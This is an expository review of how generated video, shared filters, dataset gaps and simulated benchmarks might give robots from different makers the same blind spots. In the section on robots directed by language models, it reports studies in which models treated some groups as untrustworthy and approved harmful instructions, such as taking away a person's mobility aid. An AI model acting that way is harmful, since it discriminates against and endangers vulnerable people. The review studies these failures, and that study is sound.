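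On RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark with 24 kitchen tasks, adding 240,000 generated videos to 7,200 demonstrations raised average success from 49.6% to 57.6%, but success at opening a single door fell from 59% to 47%. Training on generated videos alone gave an average success of 20.6%. Generating the videos took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors.

DreamGen used generated videos to train a robot on tasks it had never seen. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned the video model on 2,884 recordings of a humanoid picking things up and putting them down in one laboratory. They generated 50 videos for each of 14 new behaviours, such as using a vacuum cleaner, and trained the policy only on those. Its average score was 43.2%, compared with 11.2% for a policy trained on the original recordings. On 13 tasks in new places, the score rose from 0% to 28.5%.

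Later work suggests that checking generated videos makes them more useful. In *Grounded-Dreamer*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Cosmos-Predict 2.5 on simulated demonstrations and used it to generate videos of seven tasks. They replayed the actions recovered from each video in a simulated copy of the scene and kept only the videos whose actions completed the task. They then trained π0.5 on 50 of these per task and compared it with π0.5 trained on 50 real demonstrations. In familiar conditions, the model trained on real demonstrations did better, averaging 64% against 55%. In changed conditions, the model trained on generated data did far better, at 49% against 16%. The researchers had varied the backgrounds, tablecloths and lighting in the generated data but not in the real recordings, so this is partly a comparison of varied data with uniform data. Getting the same variety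 from real recordings, however, would have taken much more work.

Synthetic data may help less as real data accumulates. Kim and colleagues tested policies on 24 simulated tabletop tasks. With 300 real demonstrations per task, their filtered synthetic data raised average success from 15.4% to 29.3%. With 1,000, it raised success from 27.9% to 34.6%.

*DexTouch-WM* (2026) compared training on 200 real recordings with training on 100 real and 100 generated ones. The generated recordings resembled real ones, but whether they worked as substitutes depended on the policy and the task.

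### What goes wrong in the video

In *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), two people looked for physical errors in 761 robot-task videos from five generators. The table gives the percentage of each generator's videos with each kind of error.

| Generator | Object moves without contact | Object vanishes, appears or duplicates | Object passes through a solid | Robot's rigid parts bend | Object changes shape |
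|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 19.7 | 12.6 | 10.5 | 73.8 | 23.7 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 43.2 | 15.9 | 11.4 | 91.7 | 29.4 |
| ABot-PhysWorld | 36.9 | 13.8 | 14.6 | 75.0 | 32.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 44.8 | 30.4 | 21.6 | 55.6 | 46.7 |
| Wan2.2 5B | 80.5 | 56.2 | 53.1 | 82.4 | 57.6 |

These rates are high, but the generators apparently ran as released, without the fine-tuning on a particular robot that DreamGen begins with. The most common error may also be one of the less harmful. If a forearm bends slightly, for example, the recovered movement could still be right. A mug that rises without contact is a more harmful error because it teaches the wrong grip.

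Crowded shelves are hard for a video generator because the robot's arm keeps hiding objects. If the hand covers a sugar bowl, the generator has to show the bowl again when the hand moves away. Human infants keep track of hidden objects by three and a half months, but *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) describes this as an open challenge for video generators. Touch readings may help, since a model in *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) that received them along with camera images kept track of objects better than one that used cameras alone.

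*WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 generators on 300 robot tasks. All 13 scored lowest on the same two criteria: whether objects moved because the robot had properly touched them, and whether objects fell, rested and collided plausibly. Cosmos 3 scored about 0.58 out of 1 on the first and 0.57 on the second, while the best models scored around 0.86. Twelve of the 13 did worse with grippers than with hands. Cosmos 3 and the six highest-scoring models did worst on wrist-camera views, which many robot policies use.

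The two benchmarks give conflicting results for Cosmos. Yang and colleagues found fewer errors overall in Cosmos3 Nano's videos than in HunyuanVideo 1.5's, but Chu and colleagues ranked HunyuanVideo 1.5 higher than Cosmos 3. The studies used different tasks, and people labelled the videos in the first while an AI model scored them in the second. The AI model's scores matched human labels 74% of the time overall but only 66–70% of the time on contact and support. Scoring errors could therefore explain some of the apparent weakness in those areas, and the human labels in the table are better evidence.

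A generated video can also be accurate while the movements estimated for it don't match. Kim and colleagues checked 400 generated examples by hand and found this error in 27.

### Robots the generator hasn't seen

*XEWorld* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether world models can handle an unfamiliar robot body. It simulated five two-armed robots doing the same 25 tasks in identical scenes, trained world models on three of the robots, and had the models predict video of the other two, the Franka and the Piper.

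All four world models did worse on the unfamiliar robots. For the Franka, a standard measure of how different the predicted and true images look rose by 38% to 221%. Across the five robots, error correlated more strongly with difference in appearance (0.81) than with difference in reach (0.55). These figures are rough with only five robots, but the correlation with appearance held up when the researchers left out each robot in turn, while the correlation with reach didn't.

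Physics predictions weren't always worse for unfamiliar robots. In the researchers' own reference model, the predicted positions of objects were off by an average of 9.9 pixels for the familiar robots, 16.1 for the unfamiliar Franka and 8.7 for the Piper, which is also unfamiliar but looks more like the training robots.

Fine-tuning on 25 recordings of a new robot reduced the image error by about 30%. But after the model adapted to the Franka, its error on the UR5, a robot it had previously learned, rose by 69%. If firms A and B each fine-tune the same generator on their own robot, their models could end up accurate for different robots.

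Chen and colleagues didn't test Cosmos, and their models predict video from a given sequence of movements, while DreamGen's models start from an instruction. Still, their results suggest that a firm with an unusual-looking robot should expect worse video from a public generator, at least before fine-tuning.

### Does one generator give many robots the same error?

The worry about a common generator rests on four premises:

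1. Generated data makes up a large share of what the robots learn from.
2. Filters leave many of the generator's errors in the data.
3. Policies learn those errors.
4. The errors stay alike even though each firm writes its own prompts and does its own fine-tuning.

#### How much of the training is generated?

In the research projects, much of the training data is generated. Jang and colleagues paired ten real demonstrations of hammering with 300 generated videos. Generated videos were 97% of the examples, but the researchers drew equally from the two sets, so they made up half of what the policy saw in training. For the tests of new behaviours, the researchers trained the policy only on generated video.

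The published hours for GR00T 2, a large commercial model, give no figure for generated data. The model is built on Cosmos, as Docca notes, so it might inherit some of Cosmos's weaknesses even without training on generated clips. For now, the premise that robot models are trained on generated data holds best for small firms with few recordings of their own.

#### Do filters catch the errors?

Filters that use a vision-language model to check whether a video looks physically plausible have done little good. In Kim and colleagues' tabletop tests, two such filters raised average success from 22.7% to 22.8% and 23.0%. One of them, which checked only the video, caught just one of the 27 examples whose actions did not match the video. Kim and colleagues' own method, which replays the estimated actions in a simulator and compares the robot's motion with the video, caught 19.

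That comparison can still miss bad physics. Suppose the generated gripper closes a centimetre short of the mug and the mug rises anyway. The inverse dynamics model correctly estimates the actions as "close here, then lift". In the simulator, the arm moves exactly as it did in the video, so the example passes. A policy that learns from it will close the gripper short of the mug and fail to pick it up.

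The replay in *Grounded-Dreamer* should catch this case, because the simulated copy of the scene includes the mug. Jiang and colleagues show an example in which the gripper was in the wrong place, the video showed success and the simulator showed failure. But a firm can only use this check on scenes it can rebuild, and the check depends on the accuracy of the simulator's contact physics. Two firms using the same simulator could both discard good grips that it wrongly marks as failures.

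A rough estimate shows how much the filter matters. Let s be the share of training examples that are generated, e the share of those with a given error, and m the share of the errors that the filter misses. The error then appears in about

s × e × m

of the training examples. If half the data is generated and 20% of the videos show contact errors, a filter that misses 30% of them leaves the error in about 3% of the data. One that misses nearly all of them leaves it in almost 10%.

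#### Do policies learn the errors?

Policies perform worse when trained on bad generated data. Jiang and colleagues mixed examples that had failed the simulator check into the training set. For π0.5, average success fell from 55% with only verified examples to 42% when a fifth had failed the check and 24% when half had. Part of that drop may come from having fewer good examples.

Kim and colleagues' results avoid this problem because their filter only removed data. Average success rose from 22.7% to 29.3% with fewer training examples, so the discarded examples must have been harmful. With 1,000 real demonstrations per task, though, filtering made almost no difference (34.0% against 34.6%), which suggests that enough real demonstrations can outweigh the bad examples.

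Both studies measured overall success, but neither reports whether a robot reproduced a particular error from the video, such as closing its gripper short of the mug. The argument needs that evidence, because bad data could also make two robots worse in unrelated ways.

#### Do separate prompts and fine-tuning make the errors differ?

Fine-tuning can greatly change what a generator produces. According to an AI judge, Cosmos followed none of the instructions involving new objects on DreamGen's benchmark before fine-tuning, and 90% of them after fine-tuning on 100 robot recordings. But this score mostly measures whether the right robot does the right task. The generator may still show mugs behaving as it did before, much as Cohen and colleagues' models kept the faults of a shared backbone after fine-tuning.

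Error rates also differ between versions of a model. People found contact errors in 43% of the Cosmos 2.5 videos and 20% of the Cosmos3 Nano ones. Cosmos 3 uses the video encoder from Wan2.2 5B, the worst performer in the table, but has a much lower error rate. Shared components are therefore a poor predictor of shared errors here, as they were for robot policies.

Different generators can also share errors. All 13 models in the *WorldPhy* comparison were weakest at contact and support, so firms A and B might get videos with similar mistakes even if they had chosen different suppliers. But these results are averages, so the generators may still fail on different scenes.

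Yang and colleagues' labels could help answer that, because all five generators made videos of the same 130 tasks. Cosmos 2.5 and Cosmos3 Nano would both make contact errors on about 11 of those tasks if their errors were independent, and on about 26 if the errors overlapped as much as possible. The paper gives each generator's error rates but not the overlap. Repeating this comparison with Cosmos3 Nano and an unrelated model would show whether belonging to the same family makes any difference.

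Firms could also deliberately make their generators different. *WorldSample* (2026) generates variations on movements the real robot has just made, and keeps updating the world model with new recordings from that robot. With this method, firm A's generator would learn from recordings of firm A's shelves, so its remaining errors should have less in common with firm B's.

### When firms share the filter or captioner

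Two firms that use different generators can still end up with the same errors if they use the same filter. Suppose that in 20 of every 100 videos from firm A's generator, the mug follows the gripper without contact, and in another 20 the mug vanishes. Firm B's generator also produces 20 videos with missing contact, plus 20 with a bent arm. The shared filter removes the videos with vanishing mugs and bent arms but doesn't detect missing contact. It halves the number of flawed videos in each dataset, but the share of those videos with an error common to both firms rises from half to all.

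This is a realistic concern because general-purpose AI judges are weak on this kind of detail. On Chu and colleagues' test, where guessing would be right about half the time, GPT-6 Astra was 67% accurate and Gemini 3.8 Flash 71%. Many of the specialised tools also rely on related models. DreamGen's benchmark, *RoboProbe* and the *WorldPhy* judge all use Qwen models, and *RoboProbe* also uses Gemini. Switching to another company's model may help less than a firm hopes, since language models from different companies often give the same wrong answers.

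A model that captions generated videos can pass on a different sort of error. If it calls a certain sugar bowl a mug, the policy learns the wrong word even if the physics and actions are perfect. Robots from every firm that uses the captioner could then fetch that sugar bowl when asked for a mug. Using the same model as the filter wouldn't help, because it would probably make the same mistake again. People checking a sample of labels would be more likely to notice, and so would a firm that wrote its own instructions by hand, as Jang and colleagues did for DreamGen's new behaviours.

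### Filling gaps that every dataset shares

Common generators may well reduce shared blind spots overall. The public robot datasets all contain little dense clutter and few recoveries from mistakes, but the internet video used to train a generator probably includes plenty of crowded shelves and dropped mugs. In Kim and colleagues' tests on a real humanoid, a policy with no demonstrations of pouring never managed to pour from a can, but with filtered synthetic data it succeeded 25% of the time.

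Generated data could also make failures more correlated but less frequent. Suppose robots A and B each fail on 90% of crowded shelves because neither has seen one in training. If their failures are independent, both fail on 81% of the shelves. Both firms then train on video from the same generator, and each robot's failure rate drops to 50%. In the worst case, the robots now fail on the same shelves, which raises the homogenisation ratio from 1 to 2. But they fail together on only 50% of the shelves, so the household is better off.

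This argument is weaker where the generator is poor. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, points out that a video can show a successful grasp without containing the forces needed to achieve it. Generated data therefore seems better for adding missing places and arrangements of objects than for adding missing examples of delicate contact. It could even worsen the gaps in contact data if firms stopped recording difficult grips because they already had convincing generated videos of them.

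### How to settle it

An experiment could test both views together. Researchers would start with two policies, each trained on its own real recordings, and add one of the following to both:

- nothing
- video from the same generator, with separate prompts and fine-tuning for each policy
- video from two unrelated generators
- the same number of new real recordings, made separately for each policy.

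They would then run every pair on the same real crowded shelves and record how each attempt failed. If, after allowing for each policy's overall failure rate, pairs with the same generator failed together more often than pairs with unrelated generators, the generator would be adding a common error. If those pairs still failed together less often than pairs with no extra data, the benefit of filling the gap would outweigh that error. Repeating the test with shared and separate filters would show how much the filter contributes.

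Jang and colleagues generated about 7,000 videos with each of several video models, trained a separate policy on each set, and tested the policies on the same simulated RoboCasa tasks. Policies did better when their generator scored higher on DreamGen's benchmark. Looking for shared errors would also require training a second policy for each generator, using new prompts and fine-tuning, and comparing the policies' results attempt by attempt.

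## Which people and households are missing from the training data?

Robot datasets rarely record who the people in them are, so outsiders often can't tell which groups are missing. The clearest gaps are deliberate. To protect privacy, the developers of one large video collection cut out children, other people's faces and hands-on care. In tests, vision systems and language models have treated some groups worse than others, but those tests didn't try several robot policies on the same under-represented people.

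Robot training data can include people who steer a robot or wear a camera, people who happen to be nearby, and people whose homes are recorded. If no operator is left-handed, a robot may pass objects awkwardly to a left-handed owner. If no toddler walks through a recording, the policy has no example of pausing for one. If every recorded kitchen has counters at standing height, the robot may struggle with counters low enough for a wheelchair user.

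### The people who steer the robots

DROID's recordings come from three continents, but probably not evenly. At least 11 of the 15 institutions listed in the DROID paper (Khazatsky et al.) are in the United States. KAIST in South Korea is the only one in Asia, and Edinburgh is the only European university.

O'Neill and colleagues work at institutions in ten countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, Switzerland, Italy, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. None of the institutions is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Most laboratories probably record their data nearby, although affiliations alone don't prove where the robots were.

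DROID's recordings reflect its operators' habits, such as which side they approach a mug from and which rooms they choose. They reflect little about the operators' bodies, because tall and short people steer the same arm with the same hand controllers. DROID stores an operator ID with each recording, so researchers could check whether a policy has copied the habits of a few people.

Recruiting more varied operators can make a robot's policy worse. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 300 demonstrations from six people of mixed skill produced a worse policy than 200 from one experienced operator. A developer with little data therefore has a reason to hire a few experts, who are unlikely to represent the robot's future owners.

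### The people who wear the cameras

First-person video comes from many more people. Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS show daily life, EgoDex shows tabletop tasks, and EgoVerse pools recordings from universities and companies. The start-up Build AI released two collections of factory and manual work, Egocentric-10K and Egocentric-100K. HubEgo-100K mostly shows people practising a trade.

| Collection | Hours | People filmed | Where |
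|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D | 3,670 | 931 | 74 locations in 9 countries |
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | 100 | 37 | 45 kitchens in 4 cities |
| EgoDex | 829 | Not reported | Tabletops |
| EgoVerse | 1,362 | 2,087 | 240 scenes |
| Egocentric-10K | 10,000 | About 2,100 | Factories |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | About 14,200 | Manual work |
| HubEgo-100K, first release | 10,124 | 12,227 | About 15,500 workplaces and homes |

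Most of these figures come from a comparison by Amirian and colleagues. Build AI doesn't report worker counts, so the two approximate counts are each collection's hours divided by the average hours per worker that Build AI reports (4.68 and 7.06).

Different robot models learn from some of the same people. *Zeva-Ego* (2026) describes a model trained on all of Ego4D and 4,439 hours of Egocentric-10K. The model in *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) uses 732 hours of EgoDex and about 247 hours from Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS. If none of Ego4D's 931 camera wearers cooks from a wheelchair, the Ego4D footage used to train both models has no first-person examples of it.

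It is hard to tell which people are missing from HubEgo-100K, because Amirian and colleagues removed locations and identities, and the release contains no demographic information. It does list phone models, and Apple devices recorded 95.3% of the hours. Contributors apparently used their own phones, so the sample may lean towards richer people or towards countries where iPhones are common.

Some of the newest footage comes from low-paid workers. In April 2026, garment workers in Gurugram, India, wore head-mounted cameras for the data company Egolab, which Build AI had bought the month before. Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* reports that most of the workers its journalists met came from villages in Bihar or West Bengal. They were Muslims, Dalits (people from the castes at the bottom of the Hindu hierarchy) or members of other officially disadvantaged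 groups, and earned 20,000 to 30,000 rupees a month for 12-hour shifts. Workers told Scroll that nobody had asked for their consent, while an Egolab manager said the company had obtained it "in our own way".

This footage can't be part of Egocentric-100K, which Build AI released the previous December. But if similar filming continues, robot models could learn a lot from the hand movements of poor South Asian workers and very little from their homes. Awign, an Indian firm that films household tasks such as cutting a cucumber, may be an exception.

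Training on more people seems to help, at least up to a point. In *EgoVerse*, Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026) trained models on two hours of people folding clothes in one room, and varied the number of people from 1 to 16. Models trained on more people were better at predicting a new person's hand movements. Extra people helped less once the footage covered more rooms. The researchers measured predictions of human movement, not a robot's success, and they varied the number of people, not their ages or physical abilities. The result is a reason to expect trouble with unfamiliar ways of moving, such as folding with one hand, but they didn't test that.

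### Left and right hands

About one person in ten is left-handed. *EgoSurgHands* (2026), a dataset for surgical training, has one left-hander among its four camera wearers and describes this mix as uncommon in first-person hand datasets. Even a randomly chosen group of four people would include no left-hander about two-thirds of the time.

Robot recordings also lean to one side. *RoboSTD* (2026) reports that in 10,000 recordings sampled from Open X-Embodiment, 64.3% of the gripper's actions took place on the right and 35.7% on the left. Its researchers then compared two policies on ten simulated tasks:

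| Policy | Success with the left arm | Success with the right arm |
|---|---|---|
| π0, pretrained on robot data | 66.3% | 75.9% |
| ACT, not pretrained | 50.0% | 50.4% |

One would expect this pattern if π0 had picked up the imbalance in pretraining. But the two policies also differ in architecture, and public datasets were only a small part of π0's pretraining mixture. The imbalance also may not come from right-handed operators. Many of these robots have only one arm, and a laboratory may have put the objects on the right because the camera stood on the left.

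A robot can also favour one hand for reasons unrelated to people's handedness. Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, fine-tuned GR00T N1.5 in several ways to pick up an apple with a simulated Unitree G1. They measured the early preference for a hand as

(R − L) / (R + L)

where R and L are how much the policy moves the right and left sides at the start of an attempt. A score of 0 means equal movement, and a positive score means a preference for the right.

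From one starting pose, the robot repeatedly reached with its right hand for an apple on its left. Changing two joint angles in the right arm switched its choice, and the same pose affected other policies differently. When Jung and Park added training examples that started near a pose where the robot did badly, success from that pose rose from 30% to 75%. Two robots that both offer a mug to the wrong hand may therefore do so for unrelated reasons, and an audit of their operators' handedness might not reveal either one.

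Developers can easily fill a left-right gap by mirroring existing recordings. The method in *RoboSTD* mirrors the images, joint readings and movements together to turn a right-arm demonstration into a left-arm one, then combines the originals and mirrored copies into two-armed demonstrations. Policies trained on data built from 50 one-armed demonstrations per task succeeded 66.5% of the time, compared with 67.6% for policies trained on 100 real two-armed demonstrations. Some details will be wrong in a mirror image, such as printed labels and the blades of scissors. Mirroring also can't turn a recording of a young adult into one of somebody with arthritis.

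### Skin tone and hand tracking

Skin tone could matter even when people with dark skin are well represented. Developers who train robots on first-person video often use software to estimate how the hands moved. Punamiya and colleagues, for example, track 21 points on each hand and train policies on the resulting paths. If the software is less accurate on dark skin, the policy gets poorer examples from dark-skinned people.

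*RoboCap* (2026) describes a hand tracker trained on footage with diverse skin tones and gloves. This should help, but only separate error rates for each skin tone would show how much.

*DeltaDorsal* (2026), a hand-tracking study rather than a robot training set, does record skin tone. Its 12 participants were 18 to 29 years old, with skin tones from level 2 to level 7 on the ten-level Monk scale, so the study included no older hands and none of the three darkest skin tones. The paper describes its participants as about as diverse as those in earlier hand-tracking datasets.

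Having so few people also makes it hard to work out what causes an error. In the test images of *EgoSurgHands*, one person wears all the brown gloves, so a tracker that does badly on them may be failing because of the colour or because of the way that person moves. A dataset with only one dark-skinned wearer would have the same problem.

None of this shows that robots trained on such video do worse in dark-skinned people's homes. The robot's gripper looks the same in every house, and a tracking error would have to be large or consistent to change how the robot holds a mug.

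### The people near the robot

DROID's protocol lists the operator appearing in the camera view as a mistake to prevent. This is sensible, since the operator won't be there when the robot is at work, but it also removes the person most likely to appear in the footage.

People still appear in some recordings, such as the Berkeley sub-dataset in which background movement coincided with changes of task. A policy trained on this data could learn to treat a passer-by as a cue to switch tasks.

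HubEgo-100K has much stricter rules. Software inspects a frame every 2 to 6 seconds. When it detects a child, or repeatedly detects another person's face, it cuts those frames and the five seconds on either side. Amirian and colleagues also removed care tasks that one person performs on another. The release still has 123 hours in a category called healthcare and caregiving, but only 0.1 hours (about six minutes) of human interaction and handoffs.

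These cuts are reasonable, since the children and bystanders never agreed to train a robot, but they leave a gap that more footage won't fill. If Hub Labs, the company behind the dataset, expands it to 100,000 hours with the same rules and mix of work, the dataset will include about one hour of handoffs.

Firms could have this gap in common without sharing any footage. Suppose firm A trains on HubEgo-100K, and firm B films its own customers but follows similar privacy rules. Neither firm's robot will learn from its video how people behave when a toddler grabs the mug they are holding. Comparing the firms' rules for deleting footage would reveal this overlap, which their lists of datasets wouldn't show.

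The robot may still recognise a child despite a gap in these recordings, because its vision-language model was probably pretrained on many web images of children and wheelchairs. But recognition alone doesn't teach a policy when to slow down, and a maker may prefer to leave that to a separate system that detects people and stops the arm.

Those systems can also have gaps. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) cites audits in which person detectors of the kind used in social robots were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. The audits are at least two years old and examined images rather than working robots, so they can't show what today's robots miss. But they suggest that firms should test their person detectors separately from their policies, because two firms may have bought the same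 detector.

### Other people's homes

Only 17.4% of the hours in HubEgo-100K come from ordinary household activity. Another 26.9% show people practising a trade in a house, such as sewing at home or doing repairs for a client. A robot may learn to recognise a living room from the trade recordings, but it won't learn from them how a family puts away the dishes.

A few hours of video of people doing chores can help prepare a robot for a new home. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues tested the policy π0.5 in a home that was missing from its robot data. They filmed about three hours of people doing each of two chores there, then fine-tuned the policy on this video and robot recordings from other homes. Success at tidying a spice rack rose from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. But the benefit appeared only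 in models that had already learned from a wide range of robot data.

This is strong evidence that a household missing from the training data need not remain a blind spot. If a robot does badly in a family's kitchen, its maker could ask the family to film themselves cooking. But the families who most need a robot may find this hardest. Someone who can't reach the spice rack can't demonstrate how to tidy it, and a carer who films the task instead will show how to do it standing up.

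In 2019, researchers at Facebook found that commercial object-recognition systems made more mistakes on household items from low-income homes. In 2023, researchers at the same company, now called Meta, still found large differences in accuracy between world regions with the newer CLIP model. A robot that can't recognise a family's soap won't fetch it, even if it has learned to grasp well. But neither study tested a robot, and vision models have changed a lot since then.

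Some households may get worse service because of how robots plan their routes. Azeem and colleagues point to research on delivery and disaster-response robots, whose route planning can reproduce segregation by age and race in cities. New training recordings for the robot's arm wouldn't correct the route planning.

### Simulated people and homes

Simulation has a clear advantage here because a developer can put a toddler in a simulated kitchen without filming a real child, and can also lower the counters or narrow the doorway. But the benchmark tasks discussed so far don't require anyone else in the room, so a developer could train a policy on them without ever simulating a person.

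Assistive Gym, an open-source simulator for care robots released in 2020, has robots feed, dress and bathe a simulated person who sits in a wheelchair or lies in bed. Developers can give that person a tremor, weak muscles or a limited range of movement. Robots can therefore practise with simulated disabled people, but a firm that trains a general household robot to clear tables has no particular reason to use the simulator.

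Generated video could fill more of the gap. NVIDIA's tools have already produced videos of people falling, and a developer could presumably ask for someone with a walking frame. But errors are common in generated video. If the frame glides along without anyone pushing it, a robot might learn that it can safely move the frame aside. The developer also has to think of asking for a walking frame, and firms whose staff have similar lives may forget the same people.

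### Robots directed by language models

Some robots use a language model to decide what to do and a separate policy to move the arm. The language model may treat people differently because of what it learned from text, even if the policy's training data is balanced.

Azeem and colleagues gave several language models decisions that a robot might face, such as how close to stand to someone, what facial expression to show, or how to help at home, and varied the description of the person. Models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not those described as "European" or "able-bodied". In a second set of tests, models approved some harmful instructions, including taking away a person's mobility aid.

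In an earlier experiment summarised in the same paper, a robot algorithm built on CLIP identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races, and chose women as "doctors" less often than men.

Azeem and colleagues report that every model they tested failed. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing that several systems fail the same people. But they tested the written answers of models available by mid-2024, not the movements of robots. Current models may well refuse an instruction to take away someone's wheelchair. If they don't, two firms that use the same language model would probably share the fault, even if they trained their robot arms on different recordings.

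### Testing several robots on the same people

Testers could use the group version of the homogenisation ratio to compare types of household.

Suppose one home in ten has a wheelchair user. Robots A and B each fail at 50% of tasks in those homes and 5% elsewhere, for an overall failure rate of 9.5%. If their failures are independent within each type of home, the calculation goes as follows:

1. In wheelchair users' homes, both robots fail at 0.5 × 0.5, or 25% of tasks.
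2. In other homes, both fail at 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.
3. Across all homes, the joint failure rate is 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 0.25%, or about 2.7%.
4. Without information about the type of home, the expected rate is 9.5% × 9.5%, or about 0.9%.

The ratio is therefore about 3. Bommasani and colleagues also propose a version that puts all the weight on the worst-served group, which here would be 25% divided by 0.9%, or about 28. Both figures describe the same robots, but the second shows much more clearly that a wheelchair user gets little help from a backup.

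Neither figure establishes the cause. Low counters might be awkward for both robots' arms, or a wheelchair might block their cameras. To test the shared-data explanation, researchers could retrain both robots twice, once with new recordings from wheelchair users' homes and once with the same number from other homes. If shared failures in wheelchair users' homes fell much further with the first set, missing data would be a likely cause. If they fell about equally with both sets, the robots probably just needed more training data in general.

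## Can tests in shared simulators and benchmarks reveal shared blind spots?

A shared test can reveal a blind spot only if it includes the condition in which the policies fail, and popular robot benchmarks often omit the same conditions that the training data omits. Scores in simulation now track real-world scores fairly well, but this mainly shows that simulation can be used to rank policies. When researchers moved the camera or the objects in one widely used benchmark, some policies' success rates fell from above 90% to nearly zero.

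### Why a familiar test passes a flawed policy

Suppose robots A and B each succeed on 95% of tidy shelves and 10% of crowded ones. The testers copied the mix of shelves in the training data, so only 2% of the test shelves are crowded, and each robot scores about 93%. In a home where half the shelves are crowded, each would succeed about 53% of the time.

Testing more robots doesn't help much if the test leaves out the conditions they can't handle. If it has no crowded shelves, for example, a robot that can't cope with clutter is just as likely to pass as one that can. Even if robots from five makers all pass, the results are no evidence that any of them can cope with clutter.

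The LIBERO benchmark, which many VLA developers use, has a similar problem. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals as its training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, usually by too little to see. A policy can therefore score well by repeating a memorised movement.

### How well do simulated scores track real ones?

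Researchers usually answer this question with the Pearson correlation, r, between policies' simulated and real success rates. If each policy is plotted as a point using its two success rates, r is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

The best-known early method is SIMPLER, which Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024). It takes policies trained on real recordings and runs them in simulated versions of two common robot set-ups. The researchers tuned the simulated joints until the arm followed recorded commands as the real one had. They also put a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects, and matched the colours of the objects and the arm to the real ones.

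For six policy versions on three tasks with Google's robot, the correlation (r) averaged 0.92. For an easier check, which measures how closely a policy's outputs match unseen demonstrations, r was only 0.31.

SIMPLER also predicted a real-world weakness. In simulation, Octo's success depended heavily on the colour of the robot's arm, while RT-1-X, which was also trained on Open X-Embodiment, was less sensitive. Li and colleagues then wrapped a real arm in gift paper and found the same difference between the two policies. Simulated tests can therefore find real blind spots when someone varies the right condition. But SIMPLER's tasks resemble those in the training data and mostly involve rigid objects, so a policy that can't fold a towel could still score well.

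Guru and colleagues checked their cluttered MuJoCo scenes against 295 real attempts, including some from RoboArena. Five policies ranked in the same order in simulation as in the real attempts, with a correlation of r = 0.79. With only five policies, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.99. The matching order is more convincing, since a random order would match only one time in 120. Both the simulated and the real robots used DROID's arm and cameras, so the check doesn't show whether the scores would hold for a different robot.

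*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulated benchmarks with real tests of matching tasks. It tested five policies from the π and GR00T families in 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones, changing the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object. The table gives the correlation (r) between simulated and real results for each kind of change.

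| Benchmark and simulator | Appearance | Layout | Instruction | Unseen object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena, MuJoCo | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| SIMPLER, SAPIEN | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.09 | Not included | 0.40 |
| REALM, Isaac Sim | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

SIMPLER did much worse here than in its original tests, so a good correlation for one set of policies and tasks may not hold for another. These figures are also noisy, because each policy had only five real-world attempts for each combination of task and type of change.

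Unseen objects reduced performance the most in the real tests, and SIMPLER doesn't include them. VLA-Arena does, but changes in layout reduced performance the most there. A developer who relied on either benchmark could easily work on the wrong problem.

Fine-tuning the policies on a few demonstrations from the simulator raised REALM's average r from 0.79 to 0.88. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the pattern of weaknesses in simulation matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning, probably because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks.

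Other recent simulators have high correlations. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports an r of 0.91 over three tasks, and *DREAM* (2026) reports 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks.

### What a high correlation can hide

Suppose three robots succeed on 90%, 70% and 50% of the shelves in a simulated test with no clutter. In real homes, half the shelves are crowded. All three robots always fail on those but do as well on the rest as in simulation, so their real success rates are 45%, 35% and 25%. The correlation between simulated and real success rates is still exactly 1, and both rank the robots in the same order.

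This happens because r depends on differences between policies, and a weakness they all share may create no difference. If the researchers validated the simulation with real shelves that were also tidy, even the success rates would match, because neither test would include untidy shelves.

The ranking error that Li and colleagues proposed as a supplement to r has the same limitation. For each policy, they find the largest gap in real success between it and any policy misranked relative to it, then average these gaps across policies. The example has no ranking mistakes, so the error is zero.

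The DREAM results are a milder real example. The simulation ranked the policies correctly on both tasks but underestimated how successful they were.

Similar scores can also come from different behaviour. In *X2Real* (2026), where the overall correlation was 0.84, a policy put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, but it did so differently in simulation than in reality. A simulator could therefore estimate the success rate well but poorly predict how the robot will fail.

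### Changing the benchmark

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, four of them versions of OpenVLA, on modified LIBERO tasks. They changed one thing at a time: the camera, the arm's starting pose, the objects' layout, the instruction, the lighting, the background or the image noise. Each change lowered the success rate of all ten models.

Moving the camera and changing the starting pose lowered average success the most, by about 62 and 60 percentage points respectively. UniVLA's success rate fell from 95.2% to 4.3% when the camera moved. Some of these changes were large, such as doubling the camera's distance, but the standard benchmark had not revealed the problem.

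Adding a wrist camera reduced the weakness. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 16.8% of the time with only a moved camera, and 59.7% of the time when it also had a wrist camera. Two robots trained on the same recordings may therefore have different blind spots if only one has a wrist camera.

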